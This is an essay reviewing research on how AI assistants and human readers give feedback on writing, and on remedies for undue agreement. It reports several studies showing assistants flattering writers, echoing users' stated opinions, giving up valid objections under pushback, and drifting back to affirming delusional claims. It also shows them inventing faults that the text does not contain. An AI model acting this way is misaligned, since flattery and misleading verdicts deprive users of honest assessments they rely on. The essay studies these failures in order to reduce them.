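Teachers correct a lot of spelling, and language models correct even more. For *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) collected 3,021 comments that 61 experienced American teachers had written on 448 school essays. They gave the same essays and assignments to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and prompted each to comment as a middle school English teacher. They used another model to sort the comments into one or more types each, and checked a sample by hand.

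| What the comment does | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Asks for more detail or explanation | 18% | 28% |
| Tells the student to do something | 47% | 73% |
| Supplies the correction | 25% | 56% |

Teachers asked for many mechanical fixes, such as correcting a spelling or adding a citation, which require no judgement from the student. But they asked more often than the models did for harder work, such as explaining what an idea implies or reconciling two points. On an essay about censoring books, one teacher pointed out that a remark about easily offended people undercut the student's own argument about age. Most of the Gemini comments that Tan and colleagues print on the same essay concern spelling and apostrophes, although the prompt had asked for a range of responses.

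Teachers praised something in 22% of their comments and criticised something in 19%. In another 12.5%, they asked a leading question, such as whether the student had really proved a point. They seldom asked open questions or described their own experience of reading ("I'm getting lost here on who is speaking!"), and the models did both even less.

These percentages don't show that the models commented less on ideas. An assistant that lists every spelling mistake will have a high share of mechanical comments even if it discusses the argument as often as a teacher does. School essays also contain more spelling mistakes than most adults' drafts.

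Every comment from the better models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, passed the researchers' check for accuracy, compared with about 89% of the teachers' comments. The teachers' comments included cryptic notes such as "same comment as earlier". However, language models did most of the checking, and they wrongly rejected some friendly praise of a kind that models rarely write.

Tan and colleagues also trained two small models on the teachers' comments. The models reproduced the teachers' habits but not their judgement. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the models' comments, compared with 27% of the teachers', but many of the models' questions were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?". Only three-quarters of the models' comments were accurate.

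### Praise that changes with the draft

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui et al., 2026) tracks one university teacher's comments on individual paragraphs across successive drafts. The share of comments that were mainly praise rose from 27% on first drafts to 38% on revised drafts and 85% on final drafts. Six models wrote almost no such comments at any stage, although their instructions identified the draft stage and included the teacher's earlier comments.

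Different requests may explain why this seems to contradict the evidence that assistants praise too much. Almousa and colleagues told the models to act as a teacher and gave them the marking criteria. A writer who pastes in a chapter and asks "What do you think?" is more like the users in the benchmark that found excessive praise, and will probably get more flattering feedback.

Almousa and colleagues also gave each comment a single label. A compliment followed by a suggestion would usually have counted as a suggestion, so the models may have been more complimentary than the figures imply. The models were fairly old or small, and the newest was Gemini 2 Flash.

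The teacher had little reason to suggest changes to the final drafts, because nobody was going to revise them again, and may well have praised paragraphs that would have drawn a correction a month earlier. So the final drafts weren't necessarily three times as good as the first ones.

### Finding the biggest problem

An accurate comment can still be about the wrong thing. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Help Me Write a Story* by making three faulty copies of each of 326 very short stories. One lacked a sentence, another had two neighbouring sentences swapped, and the third was garbled by ten rounds of automatic translation into German and back.

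Eight models commented on the originals and the copies, and people rated 1,920 of these comments on scales from 0 to 1. GPT-4 did best, scoring 0.83 on whether its suggestions would improve the story and 0.76 on whether they would fix the biggest problem. It scored only 0.59 on whether they would repair the deliberate damage.

On average, the models scored higher on repairing garbled wording (0.58) than on repairing stories with a missing sentence (0.37) or two sentences out of order (0.38). They seem to have detected odd phrases more readily than gaps in the events, so they would have been little help to a novelist who had deleted a chapter the plot depended on. Their judgments were also too favorable. When GPT-4 labeled a story perfect, the raters agreed only 57% of the time.

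The raters also wrote comments, which were more often about spelling, grammar and coherence than the models' were. The models commented more on style and on information to add or remove. Tan and colleagues found the reverse. The raters may have commented on wording because it was garbled in a quarter of the stories, and they had no student to teach. Even so, a focus on spelling doesn't reliably distinguish models' feedback from people's.

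Nobody scored the human comments on whether they identified the biggest problem, so the study doesn't show that people are better at it. The models it tested are also several generations old. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) summarises an earlier study by Steiss and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT's feedback did not surpass teachers' in accuracy, priorities or tone. That finding is dated too, because the ChatGPT model tested is also several generations old.

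### Why people hold back

A human reader may notice the biggest problem and not mention it. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explained this kind of reticence with the idea of face, the public self-image that everyone wants others to respect. Criticism threatens the writer's face. Brown and Levinson proposed that the seriousness of such a threat, W, has three components:

W = D + P + R

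D is the social distance between the speaker and the listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how offensive or demanding the remark is in their culture. As W rises, people become more indirect. They might say "the ending is weak" to an old friend, ask a new colleague whether the ending is final, and say nothing about it to their boss.

Nobody can measure these quantities in common units, so the formula only helps us reason about whether people will tend to be more or less frank. It implies, for instance, that friends should give writers franker comments than strangers do, because D is lower for friends. But a friend knows the writer has spent four years on the novel, which makes the same remark more hurtful and so raises R. The friend may therefore be more guarded than the stranger.

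People also dislike passing on bad news, even when they didn't cause it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, after the phrase "keeping mum". In their research, people who had news for a stranger were more likely to pass it on if it was good. Someone who hears a literary agent call a friend's manuscript dull faces the same temptation to keep quiet.

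### The same essay, a different writer

In *Feedback to minorities*, the psychologist Kent Harber (1998) tested whether feedback depends on who people think the writer is. White undergraduates commented on essays that they believed a Black or a white fellow student had written. They were less critical when they believed the writer was Black.

Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* describes a later experiment in which 113 white middle and high school teachers commented on a poorly written essay, believing that the student would receive their comments. They gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the student was Black or Latino. They did this for the supposedly Latino student regardless of how much support they had from colleagues and administrators, but for the supposedly Black student only when they lacked that support.

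Inflated feedback can extend to career advice. *The conflicted language of interracial feedback* (Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2019) reports that White undergraduates who read a poor essay were more likely to praise the writing openly and encourage a career in writing when the essay was attributed to a Black student.

Because Harber's team wrote the essay the teachers reviewed, differences in quality cannot explain the extra praise. But the experiments compare feedback to one group with feedback to another, so they don't show how much readers flatter writers in general. Measuring that would require comparing what readers tell the writer with what they privately think. Nishen and Kessels (2022), who study that gap, accept that some inflation may be justified for motivation or the relationship, but warn that overly positive feedback can also do harm.

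Writers encourage leniency too. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Other people who evaluated the reviews showed no strong tendency to do this, so the favourable reviews were probably not much better. If an editor picked reviewers by how highly authors rated them, the most lenient reviewers would get the most work, and preference training can favour lenient assistants in much the same way.

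Leading AI assistants affirm people's conduct considerably more often than humans do, probably because of their training. From politeness theory alone, we would expect them to be blunt, because an assistant has no friendship to protect and no boss to offend.

### Checking that the reader has understood

Before a reader can judge a draft, the reader and the writer need to agree on what it says. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called the process of reaching this kind of agreement grounding. One person says something, and the other shows they have understood, perhaps by nodding or by giving an answer that makes sense only if they did. If the answer doesn't fit, the two sort out the misunderstanding before going on. They stop checking once they understand each other well enough for their purpose.

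Suppose a friend reading chapter two of a writer's novel asks, "So she's already left him by this point?" The writer says no, she leaves in chapter four. This clears up the misunderstanding, and the writer also learns that chapter two can mislead a careful reader.

When a writer corrects an assistant's misreading, the next reply will usually take the correction into account. But an assistant that tends to agree may accept the correction too easily. If the writer insists that chapter two makes the timing clear, a friend who was confused by the chapter can answer, "It wasn't clear to me." An assistant may apologise and agree that the timing is clear. The conversation then continues smoothly, but the writer has lost the evidence that the chapter was confusing.

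Clark and Brennan also argued that grounding depends on the medium. Two people in a room can check each other's understanding immediately, whereas letter writers have to wait. A writer has little chance to respond to an editor's margin notes, so a chat with an assistant may clear up more misunderstandings than the notes do. The teachers in Tan and colleagues' study also wrote notes of this kind. The models' comments contained few questions, which suggests that the models did less to check what students meant. This evidence is weak, however, because many teachers' questions are really criticisms.

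### When praise is worth having

Praise is informative only if the reader might have withheld it. In the comments that Almousa and colleagues collected, one human teacher's praise varied with students' essay grades. Of the teacher's comments on paragraphs by students with higher grades, 42% were mainly praise, compared with 27% for students with lower grades.

By Bayes' rule, one such comment multiplies the odds that a paragraph comes from the higher group by 0.42/0.27, or about 1.56. A student who thought the chances were even should raise the estimate to only about 61%, although several such comments across an essay would add up to more. The teacher also set the grades, so this measures how well the praise matched the teacher's opinion, which other readers might not share. The models in that study gave almost no praise to either group, so students could not have learned this much from them.

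Human praise is more informative when the person giving it risks something by doing so. An editor who keeps recommending weak manuscripts will lose the trust of colleagues, and a publisher who buys one will lose money. A friend who offers to show the book to an agent risks their own reputation, while a friend who only compliments it over dinner does not.

An assistant loses nothing if it praises a chapter that every publisher then rejects, and being wrong about one chapter won't hurt its company's reputation. The assistant won't learn of the rejections unless the writer reports them. An editor may see dozens of books succeed or fail and can adjust their feedback.

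A person's attention is also limited, so a writer can learn something from how far and how fast a busy friend reads, even before hearing any comments. The friend might finish 300 pages in a weekend or still be on page 40 months later. An assistant will process every page of any manuscript that fits in its context window, however dull, so the writer learns nothing from its reaching the end.

The assistant does have one advantage over a human reader, who can read an opening for the first time only once. If the assistant has no stored memory of the book, a writer can show it six versions of the opening in separate conversations without the first affecting its response to the sixth.

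Even sincere praise may not help a writer improve. Agostini and Picasso (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, cite John Hattie and Helen Timperley's argument that generic praise is often counterproductive because it draws students' attention away from the work. This applies to a comment like "Great job!" from either a teacher or a program.

### Easier to ask, easier to ignore

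A writer can show an assistant the same paragraph eight times in an evening without using up anyone's patience. Asking a person to read a draft means asking for a favour, so most people wait until the draft is presentable. By then they may have written six chapters based on an idea that a reader would have questioned in the first chapter.

A writer should also lose less face when the criticism comes from an assistant. When a colleague finds a draft confused, the writer has to see that colleague at work the next day. Avoiding such a meeting was part of a chatbot's appeal for Carrigan after a hostile peer review. Politeness theory and accounts like Carrigan's support this expectation, but neither measures how much an assistant's criticism hurts. People who treat computers politely may also be hurt by a computer's criticism.

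When an assistant's criticism is easy to hear, it may also be easy to dismiss. A writer who would never tell an editor "I disagree, try again" can say it to an assistant and get a more favorable assessment within seconds.

### Feeling heard

Writers often want to know that somebody has understood what they were trying to do, as well as what is wrong with it. Psychologists call this sense of being understood "feeling heard". The paper *Feeling heard* defines it as being able to say what one wants to someone who seems attentive, empathetic and respectful. This definition depends on how the listener seems to the speaker, so a program could make people feel heard without listening in any human sense.

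In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak gave some people replies written by AI and others replies written by humans, with labels that were sometimes false. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises the results and reports that people generally found the AI's replies more supportive. But they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. USC's own account of the study also stresses this drop.

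Despite this drop, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when all the labels were accurate, because the AI's better replies made up for the effect of the AI label. A writer may therefore feel as well understood by an assistant as by a friend, even when they know the assistant is an AI.

Later experiments confirm that the label matters, though not enormously. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) describes an experiment by Rubin and colleagues (2025) in which people rated identical replies as less empathic when they were labeled as written by an AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice labeled as written by a human or an AI. The average quality rating was 3.91 with a human label and 3.60 with an AI label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

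*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the finding in its title. It also describes an experiment in which people found replies presented as human less empathetic the more they suspected that the person had edited them with AI. A writer might likewise find a friend's thoughtful email less empathetic after noticing that it reads like ChatGPT.

One reason may be that people value effort. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people very short stories with different author labels. The labels did not change the stories' average ratings, but people who saw a human label thought the story had taken far longer to write, typically about two and a half hours. Those who assumed more effort enjoyed the stories more. The experiment concerned fiction rather than feedback, but a writer might also value a comment more after learning that somebody had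 spent an hour on it.

These ratings don't show whether people act on what they read. In the quarrel experiments, labeling the adviser as AI lowered people's opinion of it but did not reduce its influence.

### Does the source change the revision?

The most relevant evidence on revising drafts predates chatbots. In a 2008 study by Anastasiya Lipnevich and Jeffrey Smith, which Morris and Maes summarise, college students revised essays after receiving detailed feedback. Their essays improved whether they believed the feedback came from an instructor or a computer, and the detailed feedback mattered more than grades or praise.

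A 2025 meta-analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues combined 41 studies that compared AI and human feedback in learning generally. It found no significant overall difference in how well students performed, though students tended to think better of the human feedback. In most of these studies, the feedback differed in content as well as source, so they can't isolate the effect of believing that the feedback comes from a person.

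Morris and Maes isolated the effect of believing that feedback comes from a human rather than an AI. They gave 148 people a tutorial on making pictures with code, with comments from Claude Sonnet 4 at four points. Some participants knew the comments came from an AI and received them after either five seconds or a minute. Others waited a minute for comments they were told came from a human teaching assistant.

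People who believed a teaching assistant wrote their comments spent about 28% longer on each module than people who waited equally long for the AI's comments (948 seconds against 741). They did not rate the comments as significantly more helpful. The time difference (p = .013) missed the stricter threshold of .01 that the researchers had set in advance because they were testing several outcomes.

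The comparison also leaves out the 23 of 50 people who didn't believe the teaching assistant was real. They wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew they were dealing with an AI, and 26% of them said they skimmed the comments, compared with 7–10% in the other groups. Believers and sceptics had similar backgrounds, but believers may have been keener from the start. With the sceptics included, the supposed teaching assistant brings little or no advantage on average.

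Morris and Maes suggest that an honest AI label is safer than a human label that learners may not believe. This matters for teachers and editors who use an assistant to draft comments under their own names. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some people doubted the labels they saw. Some suspected that an AI had written comments labeled as human because the comments were too polished, while others took typos in comments labeled as AI as a sign that a person had written them.

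People who waited a minute for the AI's comments went on to write programs about half a standard deviation more complex than those of people who got the comments almost at once. Perhaps the wait gave them time to think. If so, a human reader may help partly by being slow. A writer has two weeks to notice a chapter's faults while an editor reads it, but only a few seconds when an assistant does.

### One paragraph, three readers

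The following example is an invented illustration, not evidence. A columnist has written this paragraph:

"Closing the centre to cars will be good for shops. In a survey last spring, seven in ten weekend shoppers said they would welcome it. Marsham did the same and never looked back. My grandmother remembers children playing in the square, and its time we gave it back to them."

The biggest problem is the survey. It shows that some shoppers like the idea, but not that they would spend more, and it leaves out everyone who shops during the week. The columnist also hasn't explained what happened in Marsham, and "its" needs an apostrophe.

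A friend reads the paragraph in a café while the columnist watches. The friend smiles at the part about the grandmother and then asks, "Where's Marsham?" The friend finds the survey a bit thin, but the columnist has been working on this for a month and looks happy, so the friend doesn't mention it.

The newspaper's editor has one space to fill and expects letters from shopkeepers. The editor writes back without mentioning the grandmother, "They said they'd like it. Did anyone ask if they'd buy more?" The editor will not run the column until it includes sales figures from Marsham.

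The columnist pastes the paragraph into an assistant and asks what it thinks. The assistant calls the argument persuasive and the ending touching. It corrects "its", recommends a sentence of background on Marsham and says sales data could make the case even stronger.

The assistant has covered more of the faults than either person, and it took a few seconds. But it presents the missing sales data as an optional extra, while the editor refuses to publish without them. Refusing leaves the editor with an empty space on the page, so the columnist has good reason to take the problem seriously. The friend's question is useful because it shows that a real reader got stuck at Marsham. The columnist could easily mistake the friend's silence about the survey for approval.

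With a different request, the assistant might have raised the editor's objection first. The friend might also have been franker in an email, and a busy editor might have rejected the column without giving a reason.

### The differences and the evidence for them

| Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Assistants devote more of their comments to mechanical fixes. | Tan and colleagues found 73% against 48% on school essays. Rashkin and colleagues found that people commented more on spelling and grammar in short stories. |
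| A teacher's praise varies with the stage of the draft and the student's grades. | Almousa and colleagues found this for one teacher. Six models gave almost no praise when told to act as a teacher. |
| Assistants can miss a draft's biggest problem. | The best of eight older models scored 0.76 out of 1. The human comments received no score. |
| People soften criticism to suit the writer. | Harber and colleagues found more lenient feedback to supposed minority students, including from 113 teachers. |
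| People do more to check what the writer meant. | Clark and Brennan's theory suggests this. The models' lack of questions is indirect support. |
| A human verdict can cost the reader something. | This follows from the reader's incentives, though authors' ratings of peer reviews show that people have reasons to be lenient too. |
| People feel less heard when they know that an AI is replying. | Several experiments with labels found this, but AI and human replies did equally well when all the labels were accurate. |
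| People work longer for a reader they believe is human. | Morris and Maes found 28% more time on a coding task, but only after leaving out the people who doubted the label. |
| Criticism from an assistant costs the writer less face. | Politeness theory and writers' own accounts support this. |

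## What reduces undue agreement and misplaced trust?

The easiest way for writers to keep an assistant from echoing their opinion of a draft is to leave that opinion out of the request. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports a test of how much this matters. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, commented on arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user, and another model judged which comments were more positive. The table shows how often the comments made after a remark were judged more positive, excluding ties, so 50% would mean the remark had no effect.

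| User's remark about the work | Default model | Model told to put accuracy before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The feedback was kinder when users said they had written the work, and even more reliably so when they said they liked it. Denying authorship made little difference, so a writer gains almost nothing by pretending that a friend wrote the draft and can simply leave out who did. Pretending to dislike the draft is worse, because the model then agreed with the negative opinion. These figures measure how often the feedback changed, and some of the changes may have been slight.

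Writers who withhold useful facts along with their opinions get worse comments. An assistant still needs details such as that the text is a newspaper column for a general audience, and Carrigan got better comments by supplying them. Withholding an opinion also helps less when the assistant has stored the writer's views from earlier chats, or when the draft makes them obvious, as a political column does.

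### Asking instead of telling

When writers do mention a view, the grammar of the sentence can affect how strongly the assistant follows it. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, gave six models the same question with opposite hints from the user and compared the answers:

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when the user hints at yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user hints at no)

A score of 0 means the hints made no difference. At 0.3, the model answers "yes" about twice as often when the user hints at that answer, and at 1, ten times as often.

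In one task, the models chose the better of two answers to a question, which is similar to judging two versions of a paragraph. When a confident user phrased the hint as a command, a Llama model scored 1.83, meaning it picked the answer the user favoured almost 70 times as often. When the user phrased the same hint as a question, the model scored 0.02. Bhalla and Gligorić also cite experiments by Dubois and colleagues, who found much more sycophancy after statements than after questions, and even more when the user spoke in the first person.

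Questions can still sway some models, though. On contested public issues, Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted against confident questions, agreeing with a view about nine times as often when the user hinted at the opposite. The models in these tests gave one-word answers, so the numbers may not apply to a page of comments. "Does the survey support the claim about trade?" is still a better request than "The survey supports my claim about trade, doesn't it?", because it contains no hint for the assistant to follow or resist.

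### One draft, two opposite requests

A writer can make a similar comparison at home by submitting one draft twice, in separate new conversations with stored memory switched off. For the column about closing the city centre to cars, the two requests might be:

- "I like this column and want to publish it. Does its evidence show that closing the centre will help shops? Quote the sentence that matters most."
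- "I dislike this column and want to drop it. Does its evidence show that closing the centre will help shops? Quote the sentence that matters most."

Suppose both replies quote the sentence about weekend shoppers, but the first calls the survey a promising start and the second calls it a fatal weakness. The columnist can take the point about weekend shoppers seriously because both replies raised it, but has learned nothing about how much it matters. If the first reply also praises the line about the grandmother as touching and the second criticizes it as sentimental, the columnist should ignore both remarks.

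Replies vary by chance, so it helps to send each request several times. If the assistant answers "yes" in nine of ten replies to the first request and three of ten to the second, the ratio is 3 and S is about 0.48. Its "yes" then depends heavily on what the columnist claims to feel. If the answers to the two requests hardly differ, they probably don't depend on the claimed feeling, but they may still be wrong.

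Researchers have used comparisons like this to measure sycophancy since at least 2023, when Sharma and colleagues tested feedback on poems and arguments. Those experiments measured the models, so they support the method as a way to detect an unstable verdict. They didn't test whether writers who use it judge their drafts more accurately. A writer could also read both replies and believe the pleasant one.

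### Asking for the strongest objection

Asking an assistant for the strongest objection to a draft can bring up points that a general request for feedback would miss. But the assistant will nearly always supply an objection, whether or not the argument is sound, so the mere existence of one should barely lower the writer's confidence. The objection matters only if it holds up when the writer checks it against the draft.

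The objection may also be false. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, print a five-sentence story in which Doug and Molly find a stray dog, advertise for its owner and eventually keep the dog. The sample feedback from an ordinary model treats the advertisement as hard to reconcile with keeping the dog, but the story explains that they never found the owner. The feedback lists possible faults under headings such as "Not Coherent" and "Lacking Clarity", and a model that works through such a list can easily find something to put under each heading.

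Writers can ask the assistant to quote the words that cause the problem, then reread them in context. They can also ask it to do the same with a published piece they admire. If its objections to that piece sound just as serious, its tone is weak evidence of the draft's quality.

Objections alone may also leave a writer with too narrow a range of ideas. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, fewer people found the rule when they saw examples chosen to contradict their guesses than when they saw random examples. A columnist might therefore ask what happened to trade in every city on an existing list of car-free centres, not only in those where it fell. This evidence is indirect, since the puzzle did not involve drafts.

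### A human reader before the draft is finished

The case for showing a draft to a person early is also indirect. That reader brings evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant, while the writer can still easily abandon a bad idea. But the writer has to ask a favour of somebody with limited time, who may be too polite to criticise.

One way to get around a friend's politeness is to ask them to retell the argument without looking at the page. They can call a column "great" without having followed it, but they can't easily summarize a point they didn't understand. Retelling may be especially useful for finding gaps, since the older models that Rashkin and colleagues tested did poorly on stories with a missing sentence. The writer should also avoid mentioning the assistant's praise, which could influence the friend too.

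### Telling the model not to agree

Developers can put an instruction against undue agreement in the system prompt, so that it applies to every user. The system prompt for the accuracy-first model in the table at the start of this section instructed it to judge claims on their merits, point out problems, stay respectful, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider.

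The instruction brought the figure about two-thirds of the way back to 50% for "I really like", but only about a tenth of the way for "I really dislike". Such a prompt may help an overconfident novelist but do almost nothing for one about to throw away a good book.

Shorter instructions are less dependable. When Bhalla and Gligorić told models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer, the Claude Sonnet and Opus models improved somewhat, but Llama became more sycophantic. The instruction worked least well when users sounded most certain. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models judged disputes between the user and another person. Telling the models not to be sycophantic barely changed a small Qwen model and made GPT-4.1 side against the user. A writer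 who gives GPT-4.1 that instruction might get harsher comments on their own chapter than on someone else's.

Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with a step-by-step procedure, which they showed the model through ten worked examples. The model identified what the user was suggesting and considered how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. It then answered from general knowledge, answered again while ignoring the user's assumption, and weighed the possibilities before giving a final answer. With confident users, Claude Opus 4.6's score on contested public questions fell from 1.40 to 0.02, so the user's hint had almost no effect. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist confident users, ended at −0.37. It said "yes" less than half as often when the user hinted at yes as when the user hinted at no.

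A writer could ask an assistant to follow the same steps, but a one-sentence instruction may not work as well as ten examples. In the test with disputes, GPT-4.1 remained significantly biased when told to imagine that it didn't know which party was the user, so withholding that information is safer than asking a model to ignore it.

An assistant that resists pressure should still give way to good reasons. If a novelist explains that a repeated sentence is a refrain that returns in the last chapter, the assistant should withdraw its complaint about repetition. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model less sycophantic can also make it worse at changing its answer for good reasons. A developer who tests only whether a model resists pressure could mistake stubbornness for honesty. Bhalla and Gligorić also tested whether models still responded to genuine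 evidence, and found that their procedure did not stop them from doing so.

### Corrections that wear off

Instructions can also lose their effect as a conversation goes on. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested models from three companies in conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. When told partway through to be honest, a model openly disagreed with the user, but after the user returned to the subject, it went back to affirming the claims within a few turns. The model criticised the same claims correctly when it was shown them on their own.

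Luthra suspects that the model was continuing the pattern of its own earlier replies, but did not test this explanation. The samples were small, and most of the tests used only Claude Haiku 5.5. Still, a writer can easily apply the result by moving a disputed paragraph to a new conversation instead of asking the model to be stricter in the old one.

Developers could instead repeat the correction throughout. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which delusion-related language could grow over many turns. The growth slowed or reversed when the model received an updated score at each turn for the amount of such language. A similar score for praise might help with feedback on writing, although praise is harder to score because some of it is deserved.

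### Do users want a franker assistant?

Developers may worry that a franker assistant will lose customers. In the study with the accuracy-first prompt, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the model. On five-point scales, people who used the accuracy-first version rated it lower than others rated the default on respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52), which is enough to concern a company that relies on user ratings.

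But the prompts changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the way it expressed disagreement. Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest that this dislike is partly avoidable, since an instruction to be both firm and warm made Gemini less sycophantic without making it colder. Users also rated the two versions told to be agreeable no higher than the default, which already agreed with them a great deal.

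### Training for useful criticism

Preference training can teach a model to praise because people like praise. Stahl and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a different reward. For a story s and a piece of feedback f, the reward was

R(s, f) = (priority + specificity + actionability) / 3

Priority is how well the feedback deals with the story's biggest problem, specificity is how closely it fits this story rather than any other, and actionability is how much the story would improve if the writer followed it. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and praise by itself adds nothing to it.

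The reward came from three small scoring models trained on 1,920 pieces of feedback that people had rated for Rashkin and colleagues' study of deliberately damaged stories. Those people were rating comments on someone else's story, so they had less reason to favour flattery than a writer rating comments on their own chapter. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 for specificity but only 0.54 for priority, so the reward was least reliable on whether feedback addressed what mattered most.

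During training, the model wrote eight pieces of feedback on each story. The method compared each piece's reward with the average for the eight and made those above the average more likely in future. For example, if the average reward were 0.5, training would discourage "Lovely story, but tighten the prose" with a reward of 0.2, and encourage a comment with a reward of 0.8 that identifies a missing scene and suggests where to put it. Training didn't require a perfect piece of feedback to copy or any record of how writers had revised.

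Stahl and colleagues trained small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their approach beat larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in both automatic and human evaluations. Actionable suggestions contributed most to how constructive the feedback seemed.

Part of the automatic evaluation used the same scoring models as the training, so improvement there was to be expected. The human judgements are better evidence. Average story length ranged from 62 to 735 words across the collections, so it is unclear whether the method would find the biggest problem in a novel.

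The reward may also teach the model to always find some fault, even an invented one. The instructions allowed the model to reply that "The text is perfect as-is", but that reply would fit any perfect story, so it presumably scores poorly on specificity. Stahl and colleagues left out a fourth rating, for appropriate encouragement, because they could evaluate it on only one of their three collections.

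### An assistant modelled on a writing tutor

Encouragement can help people keep writing, which is a reason not to remove it altogether. For *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten tutors from university writing centres, where students discuss their drafts with trained peers. Six mentioned asking students how they felt, and five used praise or encouraging language to build confidence. One reassured students with impostor syndrome that their writing was already strong.

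The researchers turned the centres' methods into seven design guidelines and a prototype called Writor. It helps writers set goals, gives balanced feedback and discusses revisions, but doesn't supply text for them to paste in. The teaching tradition behind it favours specific praise that a writer can check against the text, such as "The second paragraph explains why the survey matters", over general praise such as "This is a wonderful column".

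Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed Writor. They considered its approach to feedback at least as good as that of commercial chatbots, and educators who were sceptical of AI in writing endorsed it most strongly. They also found that it lacked the depth of human teaching. This was an expert review of the design, so it doesn't show that students revise better with Writor or trust it to the right degree.

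Tutors also respond as readers, explaining how a passage might strike someone new to it. A program can do the same without claiming to have been confused itself.

An assistant can encourage a writer whatever the quality of the draft. It could tell a discouraged novelist that finishing three chapters in two months is steady progress, which is true even if the chapters are poor. This gives the novelist a reason to go on without misleading them about the book.

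### Interfaces that look less like a person

Some designers want to change the chat window itself. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue that turn-taking, pauses for "thinking" and greetings such as "Where should we begin?" make a program look like a person on a messaging app, while the warning that it can make mistakes appears in the smallest type. Their proposed alternatives range from "anti-anthropomorphic" to "hyper-anthropomorphic" designs. The first would expose the data, labour and energy behind a reply, for instance through animations that show what the model is doing while the user waits. The second would exaggerate the human likeness until it became uncomfortable.

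Some of their examples already exist as objects, including a boombox that generates music to suit a person's dancing and a parrot that sits on the user's shoulder. The parrot is a joke about the theory that language models repeat patterns without understanding them. So and colleagues call their paper a "design provocation", and their range of metaphors is an untested proposal. Freire and colleagues make the more modest proposal of describing each system by the specific capacities it has demonstrated.

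A new metaphor may not make agreement less persuasive. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, neither a machine-like style nor an AI label significantly weakened the effect of an endorsement. A video about how language models work also did not lower people's ratings of the models' minds. A different interface might still keep some people from befriending a program, which is a separate benefit.

So and colleagues accept that unfamiliar designs would make chatbots harder to use, but argue that some friction is useful, citing earlier work in which showing several responses encouraged critical thinking and reduced overreliance on AI. This suggests a plainer design for writers, in which an assistant displays its verdicts under two opposite stances side by side. Writers could then see, without extra work, whether the verdict changed with the stance. This would address undue agreement directly, whether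 or not the program looked like a person.

### Judging a remedy by its results

A remedy can change an assistant's replies without helping the writer. Some warnings about a bias have failed to protect people from it, so the writer's revisions and confidence are better measures of a remedy than the wording of the assistant's feedback.

The researchers who tested the accuracy-first prompt also had 198 people write and revise two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote each draft alone, got feedback at least twice from one of the four versions of the model and revised the email themselves. Another model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 with no information about which version had given the feedback.

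Scores rose by 0.34 points with the accuracy-first version, 0.29 with the default and 0.24 with the most sycophantic one. The final scores did not differ significantly once they were adjusted for the quality of the first drafts. The accuracy-first version's estimated advantage over the default was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). Its users added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 for users of a mildly sycophantic version, so they did more work without a detectable improvement in scores. Frank feedback may have little to improve in a short complaint, and a chapter with a broken plot would be a harder test.

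In the same team's policy discussions, confidence fell in 13.9% of conversations with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default. Nobody can say whether the fall was an improvement, because an opinion on the four-day week can't be scored as correct.

With drafts, researchers could check. Before each revision goes to readers, the writer would state the probability that they will prefer it to the original. The readers would then choose without knowing which version is which. The Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts, is

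average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the readers prefer the revision and 0 if they don't. Lower is better. If readers prefer six of a novelist's ten revised chapters, a novelist who gave every chapter a 90% chance scores 0.33, and one who gave every chapter 60% scores 0.24. A remedy that brought the first novelist down to 60% would have worked. One that pushed the estimate down to 30% would have produced a score of 0.33 again, leaving the novelist as badly informed as before and probably less willing to finish the book.
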